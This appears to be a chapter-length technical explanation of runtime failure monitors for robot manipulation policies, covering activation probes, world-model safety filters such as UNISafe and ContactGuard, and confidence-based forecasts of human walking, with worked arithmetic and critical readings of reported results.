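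ActProbe is better at identifying rollouts that fail than at finding the moment when they go wrong. In Ma and colleagues' tests with π0 on new tasks, its AUC was 0.70 for telling failed rollouts from successful ones, but only 0.55 for telling the failing parts of rollouts from the normal parts, so it gave little indication of when to stop the arm.

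## Learning to recognise failure from the policy's internal activity

A monitor that checks only a policy's actions has little to detect when the policy repeats a failed grasp with consistent plans. But the policy's network also computes thousands of internal numbers between image and action, and some of these may differ between successful and failed rollouts. A probe is a small classifier that learns such differences from recordings. Developers run the policy many times, store its internal activity at each step and label each rollout as a success or a failure. They then train the probe to predict the label from the stored activity, while leaving the policy unchanged ("frozen").

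The simplest probe is a weighted sum. If h is the list of activations, the numbers in one layer of the network at the current step, then

score = σ(w · h + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Training sets the weights w and the constant b. Suppose there are only two activations, with weights 2 and −1, and b is −1. Activations of 2 and 0.5 give σ(2.5), a score of 0.92, while activations of 0.5 and 1 give σ(−1), a score of 0.27.

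Unfamiliarity scores such as the Mahalanobis distance can use the same activations as a probe, but they are usually fitted only to demonstrations and successes. A probe also needs recorded failures, from which it can learn which unusual activations tend to precede failure and which are harmless.

### SAFE, from recordings to alarm

*SAFE* tests a monitor meant to work on tasks with no recorded rollouts. It runs OpenVLA, π0 and π0-FAST 50 times on each of ten long LIBERO tasks. On a real Franka arm, it runs π0-FAST on 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer and putting a lid on a pot, and collects 30 successes and 30 failures for each task. It keeps three tasks out of training in both the LIBERO and Franka experiments.

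At each planning step t, SAFE takes the activations from the last layer before the network turns them into actions and reduces them to a single list, e_t, for example by averaging. One version of the probe passes each list through a small network g and adds up the results:

s_t = σ(g(e_1)) + σ(g(e_2)) + … + σ(g(e_t))

Each step adds between 0 and 1 to the total score. Training pushes the total after t steps towards t in failed rollouts and towards 0 in successful ones. A second version uses an LSTM, a network with a memory of earlier steps, and outputs a score between 0 and 1. Both versions take their threshold from a conformal band calibrated on successful rollouts of the training tasks. A probe typically trains in less than a minute and adds less than a millisecond per step.

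LIBERO ends a rollout as soon as the robot succeeds, but failed rollouts run until the timeout, so a monitor that only counted steps could separate the two perfectly. To prevent this, the researchers cut all rollouts of a LIBERO task to the length of the shortest one before comparing scores. The table gives the AUC of the summed version and the best result from any other method on the new tasks. SimplerEnv is a simulator that imitates the scenes in two real robot datasets.

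| Policy and setting | Training tasks | New tasks | Best other method, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| π0, LIBERO | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| π0, SimplerEnv | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| π0-FAST, real Franka arm | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.60 |

The best methods for π0-FAST and π0 on LIBERO sample ten plans at every step, which slows a VLA down. But the summed version of SAFE also did worse there than a simpler score that needs only one plan, the Mahalanobis distance from recorded successes minus the distance from recorded failures. This score reached 0.84 for π0-FAST and 0.74 for π0. SAFE did detect some confident failures. In two simulated examples, the policy missed its grasp but went on to the placing movement with an empty gripper, and SAFE raised an alarm although it had not trained on either task. On the real arm, however,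 SAFE's AUC fell from 0.87 on the training tasks to 0.64 on new ones, which is not far above guessing.

### Finding the moment of failure

SAFE's training treats every step of a failed rollout as a failure. If the kitchen arm picks up the cup perfectly and drops it ten seconds later, the good grasp gets the same label as the drop. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* describes a probe that also needs only one label per rollout, but learns where in the rollout the signs of failure appear. Its training combines two penalties. The first compares the highest score in a failed rollout with the highest score in a successful one:

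penalty = max(0, 1 − highest failed score + highest successful score)

If the two peaks are 0.8 and 0.3, the penalty is 0.5, so training continues to push them apart. The formula doesn't specify when the peak should occur.

The second penalty treats the sharpest rise in the score as the start of the failure. It pushes the average score from that step onwards above the earlier average by a set margin, which is 0.5 for π0. Suppose a failed rollout has scores of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.8. The sharpest rise is at the fourth step. The average is 0.13 before that step and 0.75 from it onwards, so the gap of 0.62 exceeds the margin and there is no penalty. Training includes this penalty only after 50 passes through the data, because the sharpest rise means little until the scores have begun to separate.

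To check the probe's timing, GPT-5.2 marked the start of each failure in the recorded videos. Four researchers reviewed a sample of these marks and agreed with them in 90.7% of their ratings. On average, the probe's output rose most sharply 41.7% of the way through OpenVLA's failed rollouts, and GPT-5.2's mark came at 40.1%. For π0, the figures were 47.0% and 47.8%. These averages do not show how well the times match in any one rollout, because early and late errors can cancel out.

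Hide-and-Seek raised its alarm before the marked start of the failures it caught, by an average of 2% to 8% of the rollout's length. The summed version of SAFE was late by 27% on OpenVLA's new tasks. Hide-and-Seek was also more accurate on new tasks, with a balanced accuracy of 0.83 for OpenVLA and 0.89 for π0, compared with 0.78 and 0.80 for SAFE. On a real arm running π0.5, it reached 0.91 on a new task with cubes and 0.97 on a new kitchen task, while SAFE reached 0.80 and 0.88. These results allow many false alarms, since they are averaged over accepted false-alarm rates of 15%, 20% and 25%.

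Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, go further and leave out everything after the failure when training their probe, VLA-TuG. They argue that those steps teach a probe to recognise a rollout that has already failed rather than one that is about to fail. On new tasks, VLA-TuG improved a measure of early detection by up to 30% over the best learned alternative. The method needs the time of each failure as well as the outcome, so the researchers had to annotate their 3,180 rollouts in more detail.

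### Training on altered scenes and instructions

A new object on the table or a reworded request can change a policy's activations even if the policy can still do the task. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) therefore added altered rollouts to SAFE's training and calibration data. In simulation, they placed extra objects in the scene and wrote three paraphrases of each instruction. On a real arm, they also used clutter, new objects and combinations of visual and verbal changes. They reran the policy under each change because its actions might differ. They then tested the probe under other changes, including new tasks, different lighting and new starting poses.

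| Policy | Area, SAFE | Area, SAFECAST | F1, SAFE | F1, SAFECAST | F1, always predicting failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulated | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| OpenVLA, simulated | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| π0, real arm | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| π0-FAST, real arm | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

Rajaprakash and colleagues call the area ROC-AUC, but they compute it differently from the AUC in the SAFE results. They set nine thresholds, for accepted false-alarm rates from 10% to 90%, and measured the shares of failures and successes that raised an alarm at each. They then plotted the results and took the area under the line joining the nine points. A full ROC curve runs from no alarms at all to an alarm on every rollout, but this line covers only the false-alarm rates that the thresholds actually produce. If those rates ran from 10% to 50%, even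 a perfect probe would have an area of only 0.4. A value of 0.26 is therefore not necessarily worse than guessing. Always predicting failure produces a single point, so its area is 0.

This area can grow because the probe separates failures from successes better, or because the thresholds cover a wider range of false-alarm rates. When the researchers changed only the calibration data for π0 on the real arm, the area rose from 0.26 to 0.34, although the probe and its scores stayed the same. An ordinary AUC with a constant threshold could not have changed. SAFECAST's threshold varies over time, which might explain part of the gain.

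The largest gain, for OpenVLA, is also statistically uncertain. Its p-value is 0.026, but Rajaprakash and colleagues needed a value below about 0.004 because they made 12 comparisons. The gains for the other three policies met this threshold.

F1 combines precision P, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall R, the share of failures caught:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A rule that always predicts failure has a recall of 1, and its precision is the share of rollouts that fail. Its F1 of 0.73 for π0 on the real arm implies that about 58% of the test rollouts failed. SAFECAST averaged 0.54 there and reached only 0.67 at its best threshold. F1 doesn't count successful rollouts that are correctly left alone, so a rule that would stop the robot every time can outscore a more selective one. But SAFECAST's low score suggests that it missed about half of the failures or more, on average, assuming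 its alarms were at least as accurate as random ones.

### High accuracy on nearly identical rollouts

In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) covered part of OpenVLA's camera image with a black rectangle. Success on five LIBERO tasks fell from 57% to 17%, with 100 rollouts in each condition. They trained a linear probe on one layer's activations to distinguish the last steps before a failure from other steps. Within failed rollouts, the probe reached an AUC of 0.972. A score based on how much the policy's actions varied under small changes to the image reached 0.496, about chance.

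The test rollouts, however, closely resembled the training rollouts. They were separate runs with the same tasks, the same starting positions of the objects and the same random seed, which also fixed the disturbance to the image. Suppose the robot drops a bowl at step 180 of a training rollout. The probe can learn what the activations for that scene are like around step 170. If the robot drops the bowl again in the matching test rollout, the probe will score those steps highly without having learned anything general about dropping bowls. It may also have learned to recognise how far along a rollout is, because the researchers took the timeout as the moment of failure when there was no other sign of failure.

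When Mahato and Ren shifted the camera image instead of covering part of it with a black rectangle, the same probe reached an AUC of 0.689 without retraining. This is above chance, so the probe was responding to more than the rectangle. But the starting positions and seed again matched the training data, so the AUC on new scenes could be even lower. A third disturbance, a change of colours, caused no failures, so it could not test the probe.

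The probe also gave an average of 3.32 warnings per rollout when nothing disturbed the image. Mahato and Ren had set the threshold so that 5% of steps in these same rollouts exceeded it. In a 400-step rollout, that is 20 steps on average, enough for several separate warnings. Some of the warnings may have been correct, since OpenVLA failed in 43% of undisturbed rollouts in the main test. Even so, a kitchen arm that paused three times during every handover would be frustrating to use.

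### Does the policy represent its own failure?

*SAFE* concludes that a VLA's activations contain high-level knowledge of success and failure that applies across tasks. In simulation, π0-FAST's activations during failures clustered in one region of a two-dimensional plot, whatever the task, and the researchers call this region the "failure zone". But π0-FAST's simulated failures mainly involved swinging the arm into odd positions outside the camera's view. Images without the arm could well produce similar activations in any task, so the zone may reflect only what the camera shows. The researchers found no such zone for the real arm, and suggest its failures were too varied to form one.

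An accurate probe shows that the activations contain information about failure, but not that the policy uses it to choose actions. Mahato and Ren explain that testing this would require changing the relevant activations and checking whether the robot's behaviour changes as predicted. They also note that the camera image may contain the same information. Researchers could check this by training an equally small classifier on image features from outside the policy, using the same recordings. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* reports a balanced accuracy of 0.84 for its probe and 0.71 for a general video model, but the video model had no recorded failures to learn from, so the comparison does not show whether the image contains the same information.

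A probe may also have learned which tasks are hard. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in language-model agents that work on computer tasks, in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*. To adapt their example, suppose the kitchen arm successfully delivers a mug in nine of ten rollouts and a wine glass in one of ten. A monitor that scores every mug rollout 0.1 and every glass rollout 0.9 has an AUC of 0.90 over all 20 rollouts. Within either object's rollouts, its AUC is 0.50, so it identifies failing handovers no better than chance. Among attempts by the same agent at the same task, the early monitors in their study, including probes of hidden activity, reached an AUC of only 0.50 to 0.55.

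SAFE's early alarms suggest a similar effect in robots. With π0-FAST in simulation, it predicted 40% of failures after the first step, when the score could reflect little more than the starting scene and the instruction. Such a warning could help a robot decide whether to begin a task, but it gives no information about what happens later in the rollout.

Task difficulty cannot explain all of SAFE's results. In SimplerEnv, each robot had only one new task, so the AUC of 0.85 comes from comparing different attempts at the same task. On the real arm, every task had equal numbers of successes and failures, so knowing which tasks were hard gave no advantage. The AUC there was 0.64. Both figures use the highest score in the whole rollout, so the probe may have detected some failures only after they happened.

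Hide-and-Seek also used its probe to choose between actions. At each decision, π0 proposed several action chunks for the same image and instruction, and the robot carried out the one with the lowest failure score. The success rate rose from 83.4% to 87.4%. The scene and the difficulty of the task were the same for every chunk, so the score probably contains some information about the actions themselves. The gain is small, though, and still doesn't show that π0 uses this information on its own.

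A monitor is reliable only if the correlation it uses also holds in new conditions. A probe that has learned to recognise an arm leaving the camera's view will catch that failure in many tasks, but it may miss an arm that stays in view and presses on someone's hand.

### The cost of recorded failures

The SAFE recordings on the real arm include 390 failures, and those for Hide-and-Seek include 120. The failures were at tasks such as putting a carrot in a bowl, where a mistake does little harm. The labels also record only whether the task succeeded, so if the kitchen arm knocks a person's wrist but still delivers the cup, training still lowers the probe's score at the moment of contact.

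Developers could label such contact as a failure, but they would need examples of it. If the arm hit someone once in 1,000 handovers, collecting 30 examples would take about 30,000 handovers and 30 collisions. Developers could instead have an operator stop the robot before contact and label the near miss, as Feldman and colleagues did with unsafe rollouts. The probe would then learn the operator's judgement of danger, including the operator's oversights.

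Simulation can supply failures without hurting anyone. Rajaprakash and colleagues trained a probe for π0 entirely on simulated rollouts and used real ones only for calibration. On the real arm, it reached an F1 of 0.52, compared with 0.48 for a probe trained and calibrated on the smaller set of real data. This is encouraging for tasks with objects, although both probes scored below the 0.73 that comes from always predicting failure. Simulating injuries would also require a realistic model of how people move and react.

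Monitors such as VLA-FAIL avoid the problem because they need no recorded failures, but Seligmann and colleagues warn that VLA-FAIL has no formal safety guarantee and that a robot working around people cannot rely on it alone.

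## Predicting trouble before it happens with a world model

The monitors described so far look for trouble in the current scene, the policy's plans or its internal activity, but none of them predicts where a planned movement will lead. When the kitchen arm's gripper is about to close 2 cm to the side of the cup's handle, the cup is still upright and the plans may be steady, so these monitors may detect nothing until the cup tips over. A world model is a learned model that predicts the results of the robot's planned actions. A monitor can use it to score the predicted outcome and stop the gripper before it touches anything.

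### One cycle of the monitor

Each time the policy proposes actions, the monitor goes through four steps:

1. **Encode the scene.** A network compresses the camera images into a list of numbers z_t, called the latent state.
2. **Predict the next steps.** The world model f computes the next latent state from the current one and the first planned action: z_(t+1) = f(z_t, a_t). It then applies the same calculation to its own prediction and the second action, and so on. Researchers call this "imagining" the future.
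3. **Score the predicted states.** One score estimates how likely they are to lead to failure, and another may measure how unfamiliar they are.
4. **Permit or replace the action.** If the scores stay within their limits, the robot carries out the plan. Otherwise it stops, asks for help or does something else.

A world model can learn from ordinary recordings without labels, because it learns to predict the next image, which the recording already contains. Only the failure score needs labelled examples. However, each prediction builds on the previous one, so errors can grow with every step.

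### The 2023 monitor

*Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning* (Liu, Dass and colleagues, 2023) describes an early monitor of this kind for learned manipulation policies. The policy and world model share latent states, so the monitor can alternate between them. The policy chooses an action, the world model predicts the resulting state, and the policy chooses again from that state, continuing for ten steps. Because the world model includes some randomness, the monitor can generate 200 different futures from the same starting point.

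The monitor first measures how far the predicted states lie from the nearest states in human demonstrations. If the average distance is above a threshold, it calls a human supervisor to watch. Otherwise, a classifier estimates the risk of failure, and the monitor calls for help if the risk was too high at five of the last ten steps. The classifier was trained on moments just before a supervisor took over the controls, so training it did not require the robot to fail.

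Liu and colleagues tested the monitor on two simulated and two real tasks, including threading and coffee pod packing, and retrained the system after each round of use. In the third round, the robot and its supervisor together succeeded in 83% to 100% of attempts, depending on the task, compared with 58% to 88% using ThriftyDAgger, an earlier method for deciding when to ask for help. These figures reflect the supervisor's skill and the retrained policy as well as the monitor.

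A more direct test compared the steps the monitor flagged with those at which a person intervened. The overlap was 0.21 to 0.32, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.08 to 0.20 for the best other method on each task. Only one person per task decided when to intervene. The tasks were also slow, and mistakes were fairly easy to correct, unlike a collision with someone's face.

### When the model wrongly predicts a safe outcome

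A world model can make a dangerous plan look safe. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) illustrates this with a simulated car that must stay out of a rectangular area. The training data contained no examples of the car entering the area. When the car's plan was to drive in, the world model predicted that it would jump to a safe spot outside. Checking whether the predicted state is unfamiliar, as the 2023 monitor does, may not catch this error, because the safe spot is familiar.

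Their system, UNISafe, addresses this problem in a safety filter, which replaces actions that could lead to failure. The filter uses a learned function ℓ(z) that is negative when a state is a failure, such as a toppled tower. Apart from a discount factor used in training, it computes the safety value of a state as

V(z) = min{ℓ(z), max over a of V(z′)}

where z′ is the state that the world model predicts after action a. If a state is fine now, with ℓ(z) = 0.5, but even the best action leads to a value of −0.2, its own value is −0.2 because the robot can no longer avoid failing. The maximum makes false predictions especially harmful. If the world model wrongly predicts a safe outcome for just one of the available actions, a hopeless state can look safe.

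UNISafe therefore trains several extra predictors, five in its robot arm experiments, from different random starting weights. Where the training data are plentiful, they should give similar answers. Where data are missing, they are more likely to differ. Their disagreement is

D = H(average of the predicted distributions) − average of H(each distribution)

where H is a measure of spread called Rényi entropy. Suppose two predictors forecast where a cup will end up. If both give the same position with a standard deviation of 2 cm, D is 0, because they agree about how uncertain the outcome is. If each has a standard deviation of only 0.5 cm but their positions are 2 cm apart, D is about 0.67, close to the maximum of 0.69 for two predictors. The measure thus separates a lack of knowledge from ordinary randomness.

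UNISafe sets a limit ε on D by conformal prediction, using held-out recordings. It takes a high value of D from each recording, so that a few noisy steps do not dominate, and ranks those values. It then replaces ℓ(z) in the safety calculation with

min{ℓ(z), κ(ε − D)}

where κ is a positive constant. A step with too much disagreement now counts as a failure, even if the predicted outcome looks safe. The calculation also rules out earlier actions that would leave the robot with no way to avoid such a step. While the robot runs, the filter permits the policy's action if the next state has a safety value above a small margin, and otherwise substitutes the action with the highest value.

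### What the disagreement check achieved

In one test, the simulated car had to avoid areas that never appeared in its 1,000 training recordings. UNISafe correctly classified 95% of unsafe states and 93% of safe ones. With the limit raised by 0.3, it identified only 43% of unsafe states, so the method depends heavily on good calibration.

Seo and colleagues then had a simulated Franka arm pull the middle block from a stack of three without toppling the top one. They ran 1,000 attempts with each filter:

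| Filter | Succeeded | Failed | Ran out of time | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| World model, no disagreement check | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe with a simpler variance measure | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

Adding the disagreement check to the world model cut failures by a third, but the filter replaced five times as many actions. The simpler measure, which does not separate out randomness, led to slightly fewer failures, but its main drawback was that it left tasks unfinished.

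The researchers also tested UNISafe on a real arm playing Jenga, after training on 720 recordings, 90 of which ended in failure. When they replayed 50 action sequences that had toppled the tower, UNISafe prevented more collapses than the filter without the disagreement check. This improvement is useful for handling blocks, but UNISafe still lets one attempt in five fail, so it could not be the only protection for someone sitting beside the arm.

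### Three monitors from 2026

Three newer monitors use a world model to raise alarms but leave the choice of a replacement action to other components. *ReAP* describes a monitor that combines a detector for the current image with a predictor for the planned actions and raises an alarm if either score is too high. *Foresight* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for long tasks that feeds the history of predicted states into a failure detector. The monitor in *ContactGuard* (Zheng, Johnson-Roberson and Zhi, 2026) runs only when the gripper is about to close.

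| Monitor | What it predicts | How far ahead | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAP | Features that its detector uses to recognise failure | 10 control steps, or 1 with OpenVLA | 14 ms |
| Foresight | Video features after the planned actions | The next action chunk, for example 16 steps | 184 ms |
| ContactGuard | Image features after the grasp | 1 second, from 0.5 s before the gripper closes to 0.5 s after | 22 ms |

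The times exclude the policy's own computation and come from different graphics cards, so they are only roughly comparable. Foresight's 184 milliseconds may be acceptable once per action chunk, but an arm moving at half a metre per second covers 9 cm in that time. ContactGuard produces its result well before the gripper closes.

### How much looking ahead adds

ContactGuard provides the clearest evidence that prediction helps. Zheng and colleagues collected 50 live attempts at each of four grasps on a real two-armed robot. When the monitor wanted to abort, the robot paused for five seconds with its gripper open and then carried on, so the researchers could see whether the grasp would have failed. They compared the full monitor with a classifier that used only the present scene, and with one that also received the planned actions but no predicted future:

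| Object | AUC, present scene | AUC, scene and planned actions | AUC, ContactGuard | Failures caught | Good grasps stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 88% | 8% |
| Box | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 100% | 25% |
| Pencil | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 86% | 11% |
| Towel | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 76% | 4% |

Prediction clearly helped with the cup and pencil. For the box and towel, most of the improvement came from knowing the planned actions, and the predicted future added almost nothing. The predicted risk did depend on the plan, and it usually rose when the researchers kept the image the same but swapped in actions from a failed attempt.

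Looking ahead made less difference in ReAP. ReAP uses the same time-weighted accuracy metric as FIPER, on which a detector that never raises an alarm scores 0.5.

| Policy and tasks | Best other method | ReAP's detector (present) | ReAP's predictor (future) | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| π0, LIBERO | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| π0.5, RoboTwin | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
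| Fast-WAM, RoboTwin | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.65 |

The predictor scored at most 0.014 higher than the detector, which uses only current information. In three of the four settings, most of ReAP's advantage over other methods therefore came from a better detector. Looking further ahead did not help either. With π0, the predictor scored 0.745 with a horizon of one step, 0.755 with ten and 0.736 with thirty.

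The two parts caught some different failures. In one test with OpenVLA, which had 75 failures, the predictor caught 17 that the detector missed, and the detector caught 4 that the predictor missed. With π0, the figures were 4 and 9 of 60. Combining the parts also combines their false alarms, which affected 21 of 75 successful OpenVLA rollouts. On average, ReAP's alarms preceded the start of the failure by 8% of the rollout's length with OpenVLA and 5% with π0, based on start times estimated by a vision-language model.

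ReAP also ran live on a real robot during three tasks. Its alarms had the best time-weighted accuracy when the robot stacked plates and picked up cubes, but SAFE did better when the robot folded cloth. ReAP only recorded its alarms, so this test did not show whether stopping the robot would have prevented the failures.

Foresight outperformed other methods mainly on very long tasks. On simulated household jobs averaging more than 8,500 steps, its AUC was 0.76, compared with 0.72 for the next best method. On the much shorter LIBERO tasks, its AUC was 0.89, slightly below SAFE's 0.91. Zhang and colleagues processed the images with a different network from SAFE's, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of looking ahead.

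Timing may explain the difference between ContactGuard and ReAP. ContactGuard predicts just before a grasp, when the next second largely decides the outcome. ReAP runs throughout the task, and at most moments the next ten steps may look much like the present.

### Who monitors the monitor?

A world model, like the policy it helps monitor, has limited training data, so it can face inputs outside its training distribution. Developers can add a second model to check the first, but that model may also meet unfamiliar conditions. The failure score has the same weakness. When Zhang and colleagues trained Foresight on rollouts of a policy called ACT and tested it on π0.5, its AUC was only 0.56. They suggest that π0.5 sometimes recovered from mistakes and that the detector, which had never seen such recoveries, mistook them for failures. ReAP's time-weighted accuracy on new tasks was 0.57, barely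 above that of a monitor that never raises an alarm.

UNISafe's disagreement check partly solves the problem. It works best when the scene is familiar but the robot's action is not, such as twisting a Jenga block in a way that nobody recorded. But the predictors all learn from the same recordings, so they can all make the same mistake. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that a prediction can be wrong even when the situation counts as familiar, and that the predictors may not reflect the world model's own uncertainty. Like other conformal thresholds, theirs comes with a guarantee that limits false alarms but not missed detections.

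The predictors also receive only the latent state, not the camera image. If the encoder produces almost the same numbers with or without a hand under the cup, all five predictors may predict that lowering the cup is safe. Seo and colleagues assume that the robot starts in a familiar, safe state and that no unknown disturbances or visual distractions appear. They recommend another monitor for the system as a whole. Their supplementary experiments suggest that the same disagreement measure could help with this monitoring, but it would still depend on the encoder.

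Adding more learned checks can reduce the risk, but each one would itself need checking. Developers therefore also need protection that depends less on learned predictions, such as a safety shield, which permits a movement only if the robot can still stop safely afterwards.

### People in the scene

The reported tests of these five systems involved objects, with no people moving in the scene. In some tests, people steered the arm or supervised and could take over the controls.

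A moving person poses a different problem from a block because the robot's actions only partly determine what happens next. Suppose someone reaches for the cup early in one handover out of five. Well-trained predictors would all include this possibility, so their predictions would agree and UNISafe's disagreement score would stay low. Seo and colleagues note that their filter uses the expected outcome, not the worst case, so it could permit a movement that is safe only if the person keeps still. To allow for an early reach, the robot would also need a forecast of the person's movements and a way to tell when that forecast is wrong.

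## Estimating confidence in a model of human movement

A robot can forecast where a person will go, plan around the forecast and check each new movement against it. If the person keeps moving in ways that are unlikely under the robot's model of human movement, the robot should trust the model less and give the person more room. Much of this work uses a simple model of someone walking to a goal, because the robot can then represent its confidence in the model as a single number.

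### A person walking towards a goal

The model assumes that the person wants to reach some place, such as the kettle, by a short route. Each possible step u from position x has a value Q(x, u), which is higher the better the step serves that aim. The person usually picks a good step but sometimes a worse one:

P(u | x; β) = exp(β Q(x, u)) / Σ exp(β Q(x, u′))

The sum runs over all the steps u′ that the person could take. Researchers call this model noisily rational. If β is 0, every step is equally likely, and as β grows, the best step becomes almost certain.

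In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) used this model to steer a small quadcopter around a walking person. They defined the value of a step as minus the sum of its length and the distance left to the goal after it. Suppose the person is 4 m from the goal and can take a 1 m step in any of eight directions. A step straight ahead leaves 3 m, so its value is −4. A step 45 degrees to one side leaves √(4² + 1² − 8 cos 45°) = 3.37 m, so its value is −4.37.

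| Direction of the step | Value | Probability if β = 10 | Probability if β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight towards the goal | −4.00 | 95.2% | 13.2% |
| 45° to the left (same for right) | −4.37 | 2.4% | 12.9% |
| 90° to the left (same for right) | −5.12 | 0.001% | 12.5% |
| 135° to the left (same for right) | −5.76 | under 0.001% | 12.1% |
| Straight back | −6.00 | under 0.001% | 11.9% |

With β at 10, a step that adds 37 cm to the person's path is about 40 times less likely than a direct one, while at 0.05 the person's goal hardly affects the predicted step.

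### Confidence in the model, not the person's rationality

Researchers traditionally call β the rationality coefficient, which implies that someone who steps around a coffee spill is acting irrationally. Fisac and colleagues instead call β the model confidence and treat it as a measure of how well the model explains what the person is doing, because the person may have a good reason for the detour that the model leaves out. The robot can lower β without working out that reason.

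The robot cannot observe β, so it keeps several candidate values and assigns each a probability b(β). After every step it applies Bayes' rule:

new b(β) = P(u | x; β) b(β) / Σ P(u | x; β′) b(β′)

Fisac and colleagues used about ten candidates, but two are enough to show the effect. Suppose β = 10 and β = 0.05 start at equal odds, and the person steps 45 degrees to the side. The probability of β = 10 falls from 0.50 to

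0.024 × 0.50 / (0.024 × 0.50 + 0.129 × 0.50) ≈ 0.16

A straight step would have raised it to 0.88.

If the person could be heading for any of several places, the robot can update the probability of every combination of goal and β. Turning from the kettle to the fridge then has little lasting effect on the robot's confidence in its model, provided the fridge is one of the goals it considers. If the person paces around the room on the phone, the movement fits none of the goals, so the low value of β becomes more probable.

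### Why old evidence has to fade

Suppose the person takes three straight steps before deviating. We hold the distance to the goal at 4 m throughout to keep the arithmetic simple. Each straight step multiplies the odds in favour of β = 10 by 0.952 / 0.132, or 7.2, and each 45-degree deviation divides them by 5.4. The odds are 377 to 1 after the three straight steps, then fall to 70 to 1 after one deviation, 13 to 1 after two and 2.4 to 1 after three. The probability of β = 10 drops below one half only after the fourth deviation.

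At one step per second, that takes four seconds. After 20 straight steps it would take 24 deviations, so the longer a person has walked predictably, the more slowly the robot would react to a change.

The problem is that Bayes' rule, used this way, treats β as fixed for the whole walk, whereas the model may fit a person well until they notice the spill. Fisac and colleagues therefore let the probabilities drift back towards equality between observations. Nakamura and Bansal (2022), in *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions*, write out a step of this kind:

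b before the next observation = (1 − ε) × b after the last one + ε × b at the start

With ε = 0.1 and equal starting odds, the probability that β = 10 never exceeds 0.95 when a new observation arrives. Two deviations then bring it below one half, no matter how long the person had walked straight.

A large ε also has a drawback, because the robot makes less use of the person's earlier steps. At ε = 1 it would judge each step separately, much as Uber's system in Tempe lost the woman's earlier positions whenever it relabelled her.

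### How confidence changes the robot's path

To forecast the next step, the robot averages the candidates' predictions, weighted by their probabilities. It repeats the calculation from each predicted position to look further ahead. The forecast is a narrow strip leading to the goal when confidence is high, and spreads in all directions when confidence is low. Fisac and colleagues' planner rejects any position where the chance of a collision at that moment exceeds 1%.

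Suppose the quadcopter plans to be 1 m to the person's left when the person takes the next step, and would collide only if they step directly left. The chance of that step is 0.001% if β is 10 and 12.5% if β is 0.05. The forecast therefore depends almost entirely on how much probability the low value has:

| Steps seen so far | Probability of β = 10, no fading | Chance of a collision | Probability of β = 10, ε = 0.1 | Chance of a collision |
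|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three straight | 0.997 | 0.03% | 0.989 | 0.13% |
| Then one deviation | 0.986 | 0.18% | 0.745 | 3.2% |
| Then two | 0.929 | 0.89% | 0.324 | 8.4% |
| Then three | 0.707 | 3.6% | 0.088 | 11.4% |

With fading, the planner gives up the position after the first deviation. Without it, the planner keeps the position until the third.

The 1% limit is meant to apply to the probability of a collision anywhere along the path, but calculating that exactly would require considering every route the person might take. Fisac and colleagues instead use the highest collision probability at any single moment. If a path has ten moments with a 0.9% chance each, the true total is between 0.9% and 9%, depending on how often the same route would lead to a collision at more than one of those moments. The approximation gives 0.9%, so the planner accepts the path.

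They acknowledge that this is optimistic, but argue that the robot keeps replanning and can abandon a path as the estimated risk rises. That works only if the robot has time to get out of the way, and their quadcopter's planned speed was at most 0.25 metres per second, while the person walked at about 1 metre per second.

A quadcopter never follows its planned path exactly, so the planner enlarges the forbidden area around the person by the largest tracking error the aircraft can make under the assumed disturbances. The safety claim therefore allows for the robot's worst-case tracking error but depends on a probabilistic prediction of the person's movement.

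### Replaying 48 walks

To test the method, Fisac and colleagues used motion capture to record 48 walks by 16 people. They replayed each walk while a simulated quadcopter flew to its own goal, and compared inferring the confidence β with fixing it at 10 or 0.05. They measured the flight time and the smallest horizontal distance between the quadcopter and the person.

| Setting | Smallest distance | Flight time |
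|---|---|---|
| The person walks straight to a goal that the model includes | Similar for all three methods | Inferred confidence loses no time |
| The person avoids a coffee spill that the model leaves out | Larger with inferred confidence | Shorter with inferred confidence |
| The person visits two known goals, then an unknown one | Similar for all three methods | Several seconds shorter with inferred confidence |

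Inferring confidence improved safety only in the coffee spill setting. In the unknown goal setting, it saved time but did not keep the quadcopter any further from the person.

In the spill setting, even the quadcopter with β fixed at 0.05 came closer to people than the one that inferred its confidence. This is odd, since low confidence is supposed to produce caution. It possibly happened because a wide forecast puts little probability on any one spot. In three seconds, someone walking at 1 metre per second can reach any point in a circle of 28 square metres. The forbidden square around the person measured 30 by 30 cm before the allowance for tracking error. If the forecast were spread evenly over the circle, the chance of the person being in any one such square would be about 0.3%, which is below a 1% limit. The planner might then accept a path straight through the area until the person was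 close.

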